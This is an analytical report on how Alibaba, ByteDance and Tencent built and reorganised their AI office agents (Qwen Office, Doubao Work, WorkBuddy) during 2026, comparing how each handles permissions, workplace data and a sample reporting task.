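More of the evidence supports Caijing. When Alibaba confirmed the merger on 2 July, it planned to start from QoderWork and add the abilities of the other two. *China’s ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI* (Chen and Lv, 2026) still described the same plan on the day of the public launch. These reports may all be based on Alibaba's July statement. But 钛媒体 also reports that the first internal test version ran on MuleRun's base before the team switched to QoderWork's, a detail the statement didn't include.

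If that is right, Huxiu's account is also partly true. Engineers who change a product's base halfway through and add a cloud agent and DingTalk's functions could reasonably feel that they had built a new one. A fresh start was also easier to present to three teams that had just lost their own products. Qwen Office most likely has QoderWork's core with a good deal of new work around it, although nobody outside Alibaba has examined the code.

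### Companies first

The more important change was the intended customer. Q-Team had wanted to compete with WorkBuddy for individual office workers. In May and June, while that work continued, Alibaba's leaders and product teams met several times and agreed that the company's advantage was in selling to organisations. According to 虎嗅网, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu could all build a capable general agent, but Alibaba already had a very large number of business customers through DingTalk and its cloud.

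DingTalk records who works in which department, who approves what and who may open which files, so Qwen Office has some useful information about a company before anyone sets it up. But DingTalk doesn't record everything an agent needs. 新立场's *办公Agent狂补上下文* (2026) gives the example of Fulika, a packaging company that uses three "digital employees" to answer product enquiries, prepare quotes and handle contracts. The quoting agent needs the price a customer got last time, and the contract agent needs a list of the terms that require a manager's approval. Somebody must collect this information and keep it up to date. Alibaba has shown how the three agents share it, but not how often a person still has to step in.

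At first, Alibaba's leaders reportedly decided to judge the team mainly on whether the agent was improving and whether the team understood companies' needs well enough to build features that worked in practice, rather than on the number of business users or monthly active users. This was sensible because Alibaba can promote the agent to a huge number of employees through DingTalk, so a target based on user numbers would reward the team for that exposure even if the agent didn't improve.

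Despite the decision, Alibaba was soon competing publicly on user numbers, like everybody else. On 4 September it announced that Qwen Office had passed 30 million users in its first month, over half of them business users. 王 (2026), in *办公AI江湖*, points out that these were registrations, and that Alibaba gave no figures for daily use, retention or payment. Executives may well have judged the team by other standards in private.

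王 also found that the merger had replaced one kind of confusion with another. Alibaba now had a Qwen app, which began selling its own office membership on 10 August, and Qwen Office, which had separate prices and didn't accept Qwen accounts. Responsibility was also divided between DingTalk, which had the product team, and Alibaba Cloud, which had the sales and marketing staff. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Chen Yusen had brought the sales teams together in June, unless those teams sold DingTalk and the cloud division sold the agent.

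Existing DingTalk customers could keep working in DingTalk or open Qwen Office directly. Shu Junliang said in September that they would not accept a new product if all their staff had to switch to a new screen. Alibaba also wanted customers who had never used DingTalk. One of the examples it promoted most was Guming, a bubble tea chain that keeps its documents in Feishu.

### What Alibaba added from August to November

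Most of the new features were for groups. On 12 August Alibaba added a skill library for whole organisations, so that colleagues can use a skill written by one employee. IT168 describes a senior lawyer who saves the process behind a due-diligence report, which new staff can use to produce similar ones. Employers have a reason to buy the product that individuals don't, because the company keeps the skill when the lawyer leaves.

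In late August, Alibaba launched an international edition of QwenWork for Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, in English and simplified Chinese, according to FutureCIO's *Alibaba unveils QwenWork International Edition* (2026). Japan, Brazil and Mexico were already among MuleRun's markets, so the merged product started with some customers.

At Alibaba's annual cloud conference on 22 September, Chen Yusen made his first public appearance as Qwen Office's chief executive. He presented Enterprise Context, a product that organises a company's documents, chats and business data and gives an agent only the parts it needs for a task. For Guming, it turns manuals, question-and-answer chats and training schedules into one knowledge base for almost 10,000 front-line staff. When an employee asks where to hang a poster, the agent can give the rule about posters without reading the whole manual.

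Using illustrative figures, Shu Junliang compared a hypothetical method of preparing such material, which takes ten days and costs 1 million yuan, with an Alibaba method that takes three days and costs 5,000 yuan. The figures left out the work of granting permissions, checking results and updating the rules when prices or managers change. He also said the organised material should belong to the customer, who could use it with another company's agent. If Alibaba keeps to that, Enterprise Context will help it win customers from Feishu but also make it easier for those customers to leave.

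At the same event, Chen Yusen launched the QwenNote A2, a 1,199-yuan device that turns meetings and interviews into text the agent can use. Users can also give it tasks by voice. According to DoNews' *90后CEO首次亮相* (2026), the device deletes the original audio after transcription, and Chen presented this as a way to make people comfortable speaking freely. But it also means nobody can check the recording if the transcript has the wrong price or attributes a promise to the wrong person. Tencent had opened WorkBuddy to other companies' glasses and microphones three weeks earlier, while Alibaba was selling its own device.

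In October nearly 100 people were working on an e-commerce version, which Alibaba planned to release before the Double 11 shopping festival on 11 November. DoNews' news list *千问办公* describes it as a tool that analyses a shop's sales across several platforms and produces marketing material, with the shopkeeper still in charge. It already connected to Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's own shopping sites. This is probably the clearest case of Alibaba using an advantage its two rivals can't easily copy, since so many of the merchants who would want such an agent already sell through Alibaba.

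Qwen Office 2.0 followed on 9 November. It put digital employees into DingTalk's group chats and let events such as a new message or an approval start a task, as DoNews' *千问办公2.0正式发布，支持多人协作与自动任务* (2026) reports. 徐 and 周 name the cooking-oil producer Yihai Kerry Arawana and the carmaker FAW Toyota among its customers. Yihai Kerry's finance staff used to spend days checking recipes, raw material prices, stock and transport costs before pricing a new product. Now they submit a form and the agent does the calculation. 徐 and 周's article favours Alibaba and doesn't report how often the staff have to correct the price.

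### The new Qoder

After the July merger, Ding Yu's team was supposed to serve programmers and Chen Yusen's team everyone else. That division lasted less than two months. On 27 August, two days after Doubao Work appeared, Q-Team released a completely new Qoder and described it as "an agentic coding platform for everyone". Its opening screen offered "general" work next to coding. It could read local files, operate a browser and other programs, and produce documents and spreadsheets, much as QoderWork had.

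Ding Yu presented Qoder at the September conference where Chen Yusen was promoting Qwen Office, according to 钛媒体's *一间项目室里长出的Qoder* (2026). Qoder's release notes show how quickly the two products came to overlap. Qoder added slide editing on 18 September. On 23 September, the day after Chen presented shared workspaces for staff and agents, it added shared projects, teams of agents and scheduled cloud tasks for its business customers.

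Q-Team had good commercial reasons for this. A manager said at the conference that over 30% of Qoder's users were no longer professional developers and that more than half of their tasks had no direct connection with writing code. DoNews' *Qoder背后，阿里云的应用难题* (2026) also reports annualised recurring revenue of 100 million dollars. A team with that much business would find it hard to turn away half its customers' tasks.

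In a September notice to QoderWork's remaining users, Alibaba recommended the new Qoder for software development and Qwen Office for office work. It had already described Qwen Office as its flagship productivity agent in its August results, and it gave the product DingTalk's customers and the regular attention of top executives. Qwen Office is still the agent Alibaba will promote to companies, but the new Qoder again competes with it for users. A customer who wants an agent to prepare slides or run a scheduled report can choose between two Alibaba products that do much the same thing.

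## Why did ByteDance come late, and what did it bring?

ByteDance launched Doubao Work on 25 August, five and a half months after Tencent opened WorkBuddy to the public and three weeks after Alibaba did the same with Qwen Office. The delay had little to do with technology, since by July ByteDance already had TRAE Work, Coze, an office mode inside Doubao and a workplace platform with AI features. But it had no single office agent that it could advertise to workers and sell to their employers.

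### What ByteDance already had

ByteDance's closest product to WorkBuddy was TRAE, an AI coding tool it first released abroad in January 2025. That July, ByteDance added a mode called SOLO, which uses the same kind of agent loop that Tencent adapted for WorkBuddy half a year later. By the end of 2025, TRAE had over 6 million registered users and 1.6 million monthly users, according to 新立场's *实测新版TRAE* (2026). TRAE Work applied the technology to documents and data.

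TRAE did well in the June ranking that WorkBuddy led. 黄 (2026), in *字节AI战略，变了*, reports that TRAE's Chinese coding program and QoderWork together had slightly fewer visits than WorkBuddy, so the TRAE program had up to 13.1 million visits. ByteDance therefore seems to have owned the second most visited product on the list, but it was a coding program, and most of its visitors were presumably programmers.

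ByteDance released Coze even earlier, abroad in December 2023 and in China two months later. At the time, models could write a decent summary but couldn't reliably complete a whole job. In Coze, the user arranges the steps of a job on a canvas and sets a rule for each one. *份额第一却被字节下线* (李彦, 2026) gives the example of a daily news briefing, in which the program searches chosen sources and removes duplicates, then a model sorts and summarises what is left. In 2025 Coze had 19.3% of China's public-cloud market for agent-building platforms, the largest share. But users had to design the steps first, which is a lot of work for an office worker who only wants some slides.

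On 24 June ByteDance introduced a paid edition of Doubao built around an office-task mode. Around the same time, it linked Doubao and Feishu accounts so that people could add their Feishu contacts in the chatbot. Feishu was also developing its own agent product, aily.

彦飞 (2026) argues in *吞并飞书，豆包成“豆办”* that ByteDance had too many products for the available work and that none could handle a job from start to finish. Doubao was good for light tasks but gave colleagues no way to work together. Companies used Feishu, but it relied heavily on the cloud and kept people within its own software.

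### Why it took until August

ByteDance's leaders had other priorities in the first half of the year. On 29 January chief executive Liang Rubo told staff that their short-term "peak" to climb was the Doubao assistant app. On 23 June he said ByteDance had spent several years narrowing its businesses to concentrate on AI and, within AI, on better models. 快科技's *字节跳动梁汝波* (2026) covers both speeches and mentions no office agent in either. ByteDance was preparing its chatbot for the Spring Festival Gala while a small team at Tencent was adapting a coding tool for people who don't code.

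The company's structure also made a joint product harder. Feishu's head, Xie Xin, reported directly to Liang, so Zhao Qi, who ran Doubao, couldn't simply tell Feishu's engineers what to build. The two businesses had to agree to build an agent that combined Doubao's models with Feishu's documents. Tencent has a similar problem with WeCom, but WorkBuddy could grow without a deep link to it, whereas ByteDance wanted Feishu's work context in its agent from the start.

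黄 puts more of the blame on Feishu itself. He argues that companies used to buy office software to help their staff coordinate, but in the second quarter they began to want an agent that would do the work. Feishu could add AI features, but it was still basically a collaboration tool.

The evidence for this is mixed. 黄 acknowledges that Feishu had adapted quickly to the OpenClaw craze. *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (陈 and 阳, 2026) reports that over 90% of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter also bought its AI products. That figure comes from ByteDance, excludes older customers and doesn't measure how much anyone used the products, but it is hard to reconcile with a platform that had lost its appeal. 黄 also considers the dependence of Feishu's AI features on Doubao's models a weakness, but WorkBuddy led the market while running on models from several makers.

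The best explanation for ByteDance's late arrival is probably that it hadn't expected the market to move so soon. On 6 August Liang told the whole company that AI had advanced faster in productivity than ByteDance expected, and that business customers had become more important as a result. He was explaining a reorganisation rather than apologising for a delay, but his remarks undermined an earlier explanation, that ByteDance didn't care very much. On 30 July 彦飞 had suggested that office AI was an extra service for the company rather than a market it was determined to win. Neither Liang nor the founder, Zhang Yiming, had spoken publicly about the reorganisation that day, whereas Tencent's chairman was regularly attending WorkBuddy's product meetings.

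### Four weeks of reorganisation

ByteDance announced in an internal email on 30 July that it was splitting Feishu in two. Feishu's product team joined Doubao's under Zhao Qi, and Xie Xin now reported to Zhao instead of Liang. Xie had been ByteDance's first head of human resources in 2014, when the company had 300 employees. Zhao, who was now responsible for software that companies depend on, had joined in 2017 and run a user-growth team, then AI for ByteDance's personnel systems, before taking over Doubao.

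Feishu's marketing, sales and customer service staff joined Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, in a new organisation called the Creativity Service Platform, led by Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai. Feishu had been selling office accounts while Volcano Engine sold computing and access to models, often to the same companies, and Doubao had hardly any business sales staff. A company buying an office agent needs both accounts and models, and without the reorganisation it would have had to deal with two ByteDance sales teams.

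At the staff meeting on 6 August, Liang explained the changes with the phrase "thick trunk" (粗主干). The phrase partly means putting resources into a few important and closely related businesses. Each should also be large enough to help others grow, as Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, helps ByteDance sell goods and local services. Liang hoped Doubao would become such a trunk. 黄 lists office collaboration, search and shopping among the businesses Doubao was supposed to support, and reports Liang's assurance that narrowing the company's range didn't mean cutting businesses.

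On 24 August Chinese media reported that the TRAE and Coze teams would also move into Doubao and report to Zhao. Doubao Work launched the next morning. ByteDance and Feishu published the same announcement on their WeChat accounts, introducing the product as "a new partner".

These dates make it unlikely that the merged teams built Doubao Work from scratch. Less than four weeks had passed since Feishu's product team moved, and only a day since the news about TRAE and Coze. Wallstreetcn's *飞书被拆分* (2026) reports that some Feishu customers were already testing a product called Doubao Enterprise at the end of July. Feishu's product team had been deeply involved in developing it, and it could work with a company's documents, spreadsheets, meetings and group chats. Users noticed a new Doubao tab at the bottom of the Feishu app, where Doubao Work appeared a few weeks later. Doubao Enterprise was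 most likely an early version of Doubao Work.

Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, also credited the speed to the priority ByteDance had given Doubao, the shorter chain of decisions after the merger, and the abilities its teams had already built up (魏, 2026, *“豆包工作”上场*). The merged teams had little time, so their existing work probably mattered most for the launch. The shorter chain of decisions should matter more for later versions.

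The head of ByteDance's chatbot took over the company's workplace platform, whereas at Alibaba the head of the workplace platform had taken over the agent.

### What became of the older products

| Product | Before the reorganisation | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feishu | a separate business with its own sales staff | still available, with Doubao Work inside it |
| Doubao's office-task mode | part of the paid edition since June | Doubao Work also opens in Doubao's desktop app |
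| TRAE Work | an office agent made by the coding team | part of a single TRAE program since 9 October |
| TRAE's coding tools | sold under the TRAE name | still developed, as part of the Doubao family |
| Coze's company plans | on sale, with a larger standard plan since July | closed to new customers, ending on 31 December 2027 |

In August, Doubao was set to take over TRAE's office functions, while TRAE's code editor and command-line tool would continue as coding products under the Doubao brand. But on 9 October ByteDance combined TRAE Work and TRAE Code in one program that still handled documents, reports and data. One developer complained on TRAE's forum that the program now opened on the agent screen, so anyone who wanted to write code had to switch modes and select the project again.

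新立场 asks why TRAE should do work that Doubao Work can already do. TRAE's own example of an event sign-up website partly answers this. The developer has to settle the rules and decide what the pages should contain before writing any code, so some paperwork does belong in a coding tool. But that doesn't justify a second general office agent, and ByteDance now has much the same overlap that Alibaba has between Qoder and Qwen Office.

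ByteDance has at least made it easy to move from TRAE Work to Doubao Work. In October it added a function that imports a user's instructions, skills, connectors, projects and past conversations (紫牛新闻, *换 AI 工具无需从零搭建*, 2026). DoNews' *TRAE账号将于11月18日自动升级为豆包飞书账号* (2026), an automatically generated brief, reported that TRAE accounts would become shared Doubao and Feishu accounts on 18 November. If that went ahead, every TRAE user can now log in to the other Doubao products with the same account.

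ByteDance has also lost some experience. TRAE's former head, Shi Yang, has reportedly left and co-founded an AI office company valued at $200 million, according to DoNews' *Trae*.

On 29 October ByteDance announced that it would stop selling Coze's company plans to new customers a month later and shut them down at the end of 2027. Some older plans, sold through Volcano Engine, end this December. The notice concerns these paid plans, although the headline of 南方都市报's report on it, *字节AI应用“扣子”将全面下线 团队此前已并入豆包* (2026), suggests that Coze is closing altogether. 钛媒体's *字节旗下扣子* (2026) adds that the Coze team is planning other products for companies and will explain later how customers can export their workflows and files.

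李彦 links the decision to better models. If a model can choose the next step well, fewer people need to design workflows in advance. This argument is persuasive for a one-off task such as a presentation, but less so for a routine that a company runs every day. When a fixed workflow leaves an important story out of a morning briefing, somebody can check each step to find where it was dropped. Companies pay for this predictability, so ByteDance may have to build something similar to Coze into Doubao Work.

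In August ByteDance promised that the reorganisation wouldn't affect existing users' rights. It has kept to the wording of that promise, since customers can use their plans until their contracts or the plans run out. But a company that put its daily routines into Coze now has to move them by the end of 2027, and as of early November it didn't know how. ByteDance was still selling Coze as a growing product in July, when the standard plan went from two seats to five and from 498 to 980 yuan a month. Such a company has good reason to be careful about building its next routines in Doubao Work.

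### Turning existing users into Doubao Work users

Above all, ByteDance brought existing users of its software to the market. Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026) cites QuestMobile's count of 382.3 million monthly Doubao users in June. The next four apps on Caixin's chart, Qwen, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Ant Afu, add up to 376 million, though that total must count many people more than once.

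If 1% of Doubao's users took up Doubao Work, it would gain 3.8 million people. Gaining as many from Feishu would take nearly 13% of its 30 million users. But most people don't use a chatbot for office work. Doubao's total includes people who ask about recipes and homework, probably on a phone, and ByteDance doesn't publish how many use Doubao on a computer at work.

Doubao Work is a standalone desktop program that also opens inside Doubao's desktop app and Feishu. In the Doubao app, ByteDance can reach people when they need more than a chatbot. Someone who has just had a sales report summarised, for example, may well want slides made from it, and can use Doubao Work in the same program. These users already have an account, know the brand and understand what AI is for, so ByteDance only has to tell them that it can now complete the whole task. Tencent, by contrast, never gave WorkBuddy a place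 on WeChat's main screen.

Feishu reaches fewer people, but it reaches them while they are working. Anyone who updates the app sees Doubao Work along the bottom, next to the chats and documents it may need, so a first attempt is more likely to succeed. Colleagues can then see the result in the group chat and try Doubao Work themselves, which rarely happens when someone uses a chatbot alone.

ByteDance strengthened this connection on 15 September with Feishu 8.0, which opened Feishu's data and tools to agents, according to 界面新闻's *飞书与豆包工作首次协同亮相，字节加码AI办公* (2026). On 3 December it let companies create shared "AI coworkers" in Feishu, as 上观新闻's *豆包工作向企业开放 “AI同事”，支持团队共用AI、协同开展工作* (2026) reports. Employees could then come across the agent through their team without choosing to install it.

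The standalone program is for people looking for an office agent, including those who already use a competitor's. The import function that moves TRAE Work users also works with ChatGPT and Claude Code. It is meant to make switching less tedious for people whose current agent has learned how they like their reports. 紫牛新闻 doesn't name WorkBuddy or Qwen Office among the supported products, although their users would be the more obvious targets in China.

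TechNode's *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access* (2026) reports that anyone who downloaded the desktop program or updated the app could get 30 days of free subscription access. A month suits an office product because any monthly chore comes up at least once, and someone who has let the agent prepare one expense report may not want to do the next by hand. The free trial also means that user counts from the first weeks include many people who hadn't yet had to decide whether to pay. eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026) notes that ByteDance hadn't announced what users would pay after the trial.

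Wang Peng told 魏 that Doubao Work and Qwen Office aren't directly comparable, because Alibaba's product is mainly for companies while ByteDance also wants to reach the general public. Winning either group could help ByteDance win the other. An employee who already likes using Doubao Work at home is an easy customer for Feishu's sales team. Tencent similarly hopes people will bring WorkBuddy to their employers.

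Companies and consumers also want different things. 陈 and 阳 point out that companies need a tool that gets the job done without mistakes, and that ByteDance will have to watch renewals and revenue per user instead of its usual daily user counts. A consumer may forgive a bad slide, particularly during a free month, but an accounts department that finds one wrong total will check every total after that, so the agent will save it very little time. Zhao's team has far more experience with consumers, which is presumably why ByteDance needed Feishu's people as much as Feishu's customers.

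### Did work need an app of its own?

ByteDance had put the office-task mode inside Doubao in June, but it made Doubao Work a separate product. One commentator's explanation is that a crowded app makes it harder to tell what the user wants. Someone who types "sort out the Wang contract" into a chatbot could want an explanation of the contract, suggested changes or an edited file. In a program that exists only for work, the agent can more safely assume that they want a finished file.

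A wrong guess about what the user wants does more harm with an agent than with a chatbot. If the agent starts a long task when the user only had a question, it wastes time and computing power, and may alter a file that nobody wanted changed. If it only gives an answer when the user wanted the work done, the user may conclude that the product can't do the work.

But the argument only shows that people need a clear way to indicate that they are working, and a button can do that. On 10 July OpenAI released a ChatGPT desktop program with separate areas for chat, work and coding, and retired its standalone coding program, Codex. Anthropic had put chat, Cowork and coding together in Claude's desktop program in May. In both programs, users indicate the kind of task by choosing an area, just as they would by opening a separate app. Doubao Work itself opens inside Doubao, so ByteDance evidently doesn't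 believe that work needs a separate app.

彦飞 made the opposite case four weeks before the launch, arguing that a chatbot is the best place for an office agent because people already know how to use one, it runs on any phone, and other services fit into it easily. His main example is Codex, whose users grew more than sevenfold in five months after joining ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined desktop program was only 20 days old when he wrote, so most of the five months came before it. People may also have come because the coding agent had improved. He also reports that Codex and ChatGPT's work mode together passed 8 million weekly users within days of the merger, but many of them must have been using Codex already.

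Other reasons for a separate product are stronger than the user's intention. An agent that opens files and controls a computer needs permissions that someone asking for a recipe has no reason to give, and it is easier to ask for them in a program meant for work. Employers may also prefer to approve a program without a general chatbot attached. A separate name also gives the salespeople who now work for Volcano Engine something easier to sell than "the office mode in Doubao". ByteDance itself mentioned only better coordination of products and technical resources in its statement to Caixin.

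ByteDance is therefore trying both approaches at once. It could find out which works better by comparing how often people who start in each place finish a task and come back with another, but it has published no such comparison. According to *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026), ByteDance announced in November that Doubao Work had over 8 million daily users, but did not say how many of them had opened it in Doubao, in Feishu or in Doubao Work's own program.

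## How does each product carry out a task?

Suppose an account manager has to write a client report using notes from last week's meeting, a sales spreadsheet and some web pages, then send it to a colleague. Doubao Work, WorkBuddy and Qwen Office can all take on this job from a single request. How well they can start depends largely on which workplace platform holds the notes.

Reviewers have tested most of the steps separately. 智东西's *深度体验豆包工作48小时，我发现通用Agent搞不定的企业场景，它有了新解法* (2026) covers Doubao Work just after its launch in August. 智东西's *腾讯WorkBuddy、企业微信联手了！* (2026) covers WorkBuddy's new WeCom version in October. 光子星球's *千问办公实测* (2026) covers Qwen Office at the start of public testing. Alibaba has since added Enterprise Context and released version 2.0, which may have closed some of the gaps the review found.

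### Asking for the report

The manager can type the request into Doubao Work's own program, Doubao's desktop app or Feishu. WorkBuddy users can message a chatbot in their WeCom contact list or open the desktop program, and Tencent keeps the two in sync. But 智东西 found that if someone already used WorkBuddy with a different login, their data doesn't carry over to the WeCom account.

Before starting, Qwen Office asked 光子星球's reviewer what format the report should take, which is useful because a web page won't help a colleague who needs slides. 智东西 specified the source file, headings and title in its request to WorkBuddy, and told the agent not to invent missing information and to mark anything it couldn't confirm. That left WorkBuddy little to ask. A manager who types one line may well get a worse result than 智东西 did.

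### Finding the meeting notes

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy | Qwen Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Feishu | WeCom | DingTalk |
| Chats | any the user may read | through WeCom's own assistant, or forwarded by hand | group chats |
| Documents, meetings and calendars | any the user may open | direct connection; employees must consent for meetings and mail | calendars, meetings and minutes in the August test |
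| Approvals | AI coworkers can handle them | not available in October | an approval can start a task since November |

With a Feishu login, Doubao Work can search the chats, documents, meeting notes and calendar entries that the manager can already open. It applies Feishu's existing permissions, so the company doesn't have to write new rules for the agent. DoNews' *豆包工作正式发布* (2026) adds that ByteDance keeps personal and company data apart.

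The agent also inherits any mistakes in those permissions. A salary file accidentally shared with the whole company is fairly safe while nobody knows where to look, but an agent that searches everything could bring it up in answer to an ordinary question.

WorkBuddy joined WeCom's contact list on 14 October. 财新网's *腾讯AI办公智能体WorkBuddy打通企业微信* (2026) calls such links between agents and their developers' messaging apps a major feature of this year's contest. The new version gives WorkBuddy access to ten kinds of WeCom function, including messages, documents, meetings and the online drive. Only companies that WeCom has verified can use it, and they must authorise the access. Employees must also consent before WorkBuddy reads their meetings or mail, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯WorkBuddy接入企业微信* (2026).

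WorkBuddy connects directly to documents, calendars, meetings, to-do lists and mail. For chat records, it has to go through Dayuan (大圆), WeCom's own AI assistant, which searches, reads and sends the messages. 郑 explains that this arrangement stops WorkBuddy from directly reading what other employees wrote, and that the two agents exchange information only with sufficient authorisation.

WorkBuddy could still carry out an ordinary request through Dayuan, producing a summary of the past seven days in a group chat when 智东西 asked for one in a single sentence. So the arrangement seems to let WeCom refuse individual requests without blocking them all. It is unclear which requests Dayuan would refuse, since neither 智东西 nor 郑 gives an example.

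The manager can also select messages in WeCom and forward them to WorkBuddy, which opens any documents or calendar entries they mention. WeChat has allowed the same since 4 September, according to 钛媒体's *微信聊天记录支持Workbuddy调用* (2026). Forwarding takes longer than a search, but the manager sees exactly what the agent receives. Forwarding is also useful for a client report, because the client may well be on WeChat.

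Tencent's strongest argument for WeCom is that it contains conversations with customers as well as colleagues. IT168's *腾讯AI办公再进一步，企业微信与WorkBuddy 深度联合* (2026) describes WorkBuddy as having gained a company's complete context, but that is an exaggeration because chats still require a second agent and WorkBuddy still can't process approvals.

光子星球 tested Qwen Office on a DingTalk group with about 400 messages from five days of product development. The agent turned them into a web page with each day's conclusions, a list of tasks with names, and a column of disagreements, including one between two groups of engineers about a data format. It also checked three people's calendars, booked a meeting and wrote the minutes afterwards. If Qwen Office had taken the minutes of the client meeting, the account manager's notes would already be sorted into decisions, open questions and tasks.

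In August, IT168 described the connection to DingTalk's chats as preliminary and said company databases and workflows were still to come. The reviewer doesn't mention whether the other group members had to agree before the agent read their messages.

### Planning and doing the work

Doubao Work began its research for 智东西 by reading a built-in skill for industry research. It used this to outline market size, profits, competitors, technology, policy and trends, then wrote a Feishu document of about 25,000 characters with 47 traceable sources. Few clients would read that much, but the manager can check the sources and ask for a shorter version. The reviewer then had the document turned into slides.

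Qwen Office also made a list of tasks and worked through it, producing a market report of roughly 2,000 characters in about 40 seconds. The October reviews of WorkBuddy focus on finished results and don't describe a plan that the user sees first. At launch, ByteDance didn't explain whether users can correct Doubao Work's plan before the work starts, which could prevent the agent from spending half an hour on the wrong question.

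In Doubao Work, the manager can also put together a team of agents. For a data report, one agent handles the figures, another the research and a third the design. Each has a narrower job, so its instructions can be more specific. ByteDance didn't explain what happens if the data and research agents find different totals for the same market.

光子星球 gave Qwen Office a spreadsheet of 500 sales records and asked for totals by region, each region's share, the three best salespeople and a bar chart. The review describes a table, the three names and a pie chart instead of the bar chart. This is a small error, but the manager would have to notice it before the colleague does.

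A model can't practically read millions of rows, so for large files the agent writes a program to do the calculation. Shanghai Jahwa, a cosmetics company, used WorkBuddy this way to check its monthly delivery and storage bills, according to 紫牛新闻's *WorkBuddy入职上海家化* (2026). Zhang Ying, a supply-chain manager, broke the job into steps and had WorkBuddy write a script to carry them out. She then tested the script on 18 months of old data, about 60 million rows, and wrote the problems she found into a skill.

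The company says a monthly job that took five or six working days now takes under 20 minutes. Much of the reliability came from Zhang, who knew the bills and had old results to compare with. An account manager with a new client has no old results to use this way.

To use material in other software, the agent needs a connector or has to operate the screen as a person would. With the user's authorisation, Doubao Work can browse websites, fill in forms and work in specialist programs. Screen control is slower than a connector and can fail when a button moves, but it works with old programs that the agent can't access any other way.

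### Where the work runs

All three companies offer desktop programs, so their agents can work on files stored on a user's laptop, such as a spreadsheet. 智东西 had WorkBuddy take the invoices out of a day's email and save them in a folder on the desktop, which requires access to both the company's mail and the user's own files.

On Windows, Doubao Work's agent operates programs in a sandbox, a separate desktop, while the user keeps working on the ordinary one. It does this because an agent that controls the mouse can get in the user's way, and its mistakes can damage real files. 洞见新研社's *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”，是新插件还是新同事？* (2026) reports that the user can watch the agent, pause it, take over or go back to an earlier state. Going back can undo a bad edit to a file, but it can't recall an email or remove an order from somebody else's system.

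For long tasks, Doubao Work can use a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre that keeps working when the manager's own computer is off. Qwen Office has a cloud agent that does much the same. A writer for 光子星球 used it to collect overnight news about American AI companies and post a briefing to a DingTalk group by morning. WorkBuddy's enterprise edition has "digital employees" that run in Tencent's cloud, and ordinary WorkBuddy users can schedule tasks and have the results sent to WeCom.

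A cloud computer can't open a spreadsheet stored only on a switched-off laptop, so somebody has to upload the file first. If the file contains a client's sales figures, the manager's employer would want to know where the copy goes and when the supplier deletes it. ByteDance's launch announcement covered encryption and audit records but not how long a cloud computer keeps its files.

Phone remote control instead keeps the work on the manager's computer and shows its screen on the phone. WorkBuddy added this on 29 October. The screen appears in a small window above the conversation, and the manager can enlarge it and operate the computer by touch (Wu, 2026, *Tencent’s WorkBuddy adds remote control*). If the agent gets stuck because a login has expired, the manager can log in from the phone and let it continue.

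The computer must stay on, with WorkBuddy online. Tencent allows only one authenticated phone per computer at a time, encrypts the connection and doesn't record the screen or what the user types. Employers may want a record of who operated a work computer from outside the office, but Tencent was still working on audit logs and permission levels for companies when it launched the feature.

Doubao Work launched with phone control, though ByteDance gave less detail about the safeguards. Alibaba had promised a separate phone app for Qwen Office but had not released it when public testing began.

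### Correcting and sending the report

When the manager finds a wrong paragraph in the draft, they can select it in Doubao Work and have the agent change only that part. They can do the same with part of a table, slide or web page. This saves computing and is safer, because an agent that rewrites a whole report to fix one paragraph may change a correct figure on another page, and the manager would have to check everything again.

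光子星球 revised its Qwen Office draft by telling the agent what to change. The reviewer asked it to expand the part about consumer preferences into a chapter, and the agent added percentages and sources. WorkBuddy can edit WeCom's online documents, spreadsheets and slides. 魏 also mentions a function that lets a person and the agent write in the same document, but doesn't describe what happens when both change the same sentence.

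The products seem to differ more when the report is ready to send. Before WorkBuddy sends a message or file to a colleague, the manager has to confirm the recipient and the content. In a test by 爱范儿 (2026), *企业微信和 WorkBuddy 组了个王炸局*, WorkBuddy also showed the proposed name and three members of a group chat for confirmation before creating it.

But the same article shows WorkBuddy posting a reminder "automatically" in a project group, and scheduled tasks also deliver their results without anyone present. The confirmation probably applies when WorkBuddy sends something in the user's name, not when the chatbot posts as itself. If so, a wrong figure in a scheduled report could reach the whole group before the manager has read it.

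When 光子星球's reviewer asked Qwen Office to chase a colleague about a client's price, it immediately sent a "Ding", DingTalk's urgent notification. The reviewer does not mention being asked to confirm first. The request was clear, so asking might only have been annoying, but a manager with two colleagues of the same name would want to see which one the agent had picked.

Doubao Work saves finished material in Feishu, where colleagues can edit and share it. ByteDance requires the user's authorisation before the agent controls a browser or computer. At launch, ByteDance didn't list which actions, such as sending a file outside the company, need another confirmation.

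Sending the report also exposes a weakness of inherited permissions. They limit the agent to files the manager can open, but the colleague who receives the report may have less access. If the report includes a discount from a document that only managers can open, the colleague learns the discount anyway. People also make this mistake without AI, but an agent makes it easier because the manager may not know which files the figures came from.

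### Saving the method

The manager can save the method as a skill for next month's client report. 爱范儿's editors asked WorkBuddy to go through their old discussions, work out how they chose stories and save the criteria. They could then schedule a daily search for up to ten new stories, and an editor would still make the final choice.

Colleagues can use such skills too, so one department at Shanghai Jahwa can adopt a process that another has tested. WorkBuddy's library, which Tencent upgraded in August, keeps source material and finished work together under one set of permissions, according to 第一财经's *WorkBuddy升级“资料库”能力* (2026). A marketing manager at Jahwa had been running his own server to share a weekly web page with colleagues, and could now use the library instead.

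Alibaba added an organisation-wide skill library to Qwen Office in August. Doubao Work offers skills for fields such as finance and research, and ByteDance has more recently added "workbenches", ready-made workspaces for professions including medicine and teaching.

数智前线's *WorkBuddy又有大动作* (2026) cites Wang Xingwang, chief information officer of the solar manufacturer JinkoSolar, who wants agent platforms to turn employees' saved rules, skills and memories into company assets. An account manager may not want to hand over a method that took months to develop. Someone also has to keep each shared skill up to date. If the company changes its discount rules and nobody updates the skill, every new report made with it will contain the same mistake.

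### ByteDance's AI coworkers

The agent in the example so far works for one manager, but the AI coworkers that ByteDance opened to companies on 3 December work for a whole team. ByteDance introduced them on 15 September as Doubao Work Partner. It puts the number of connected companies at more than 1,000 (TechNode, *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers*, 2026).

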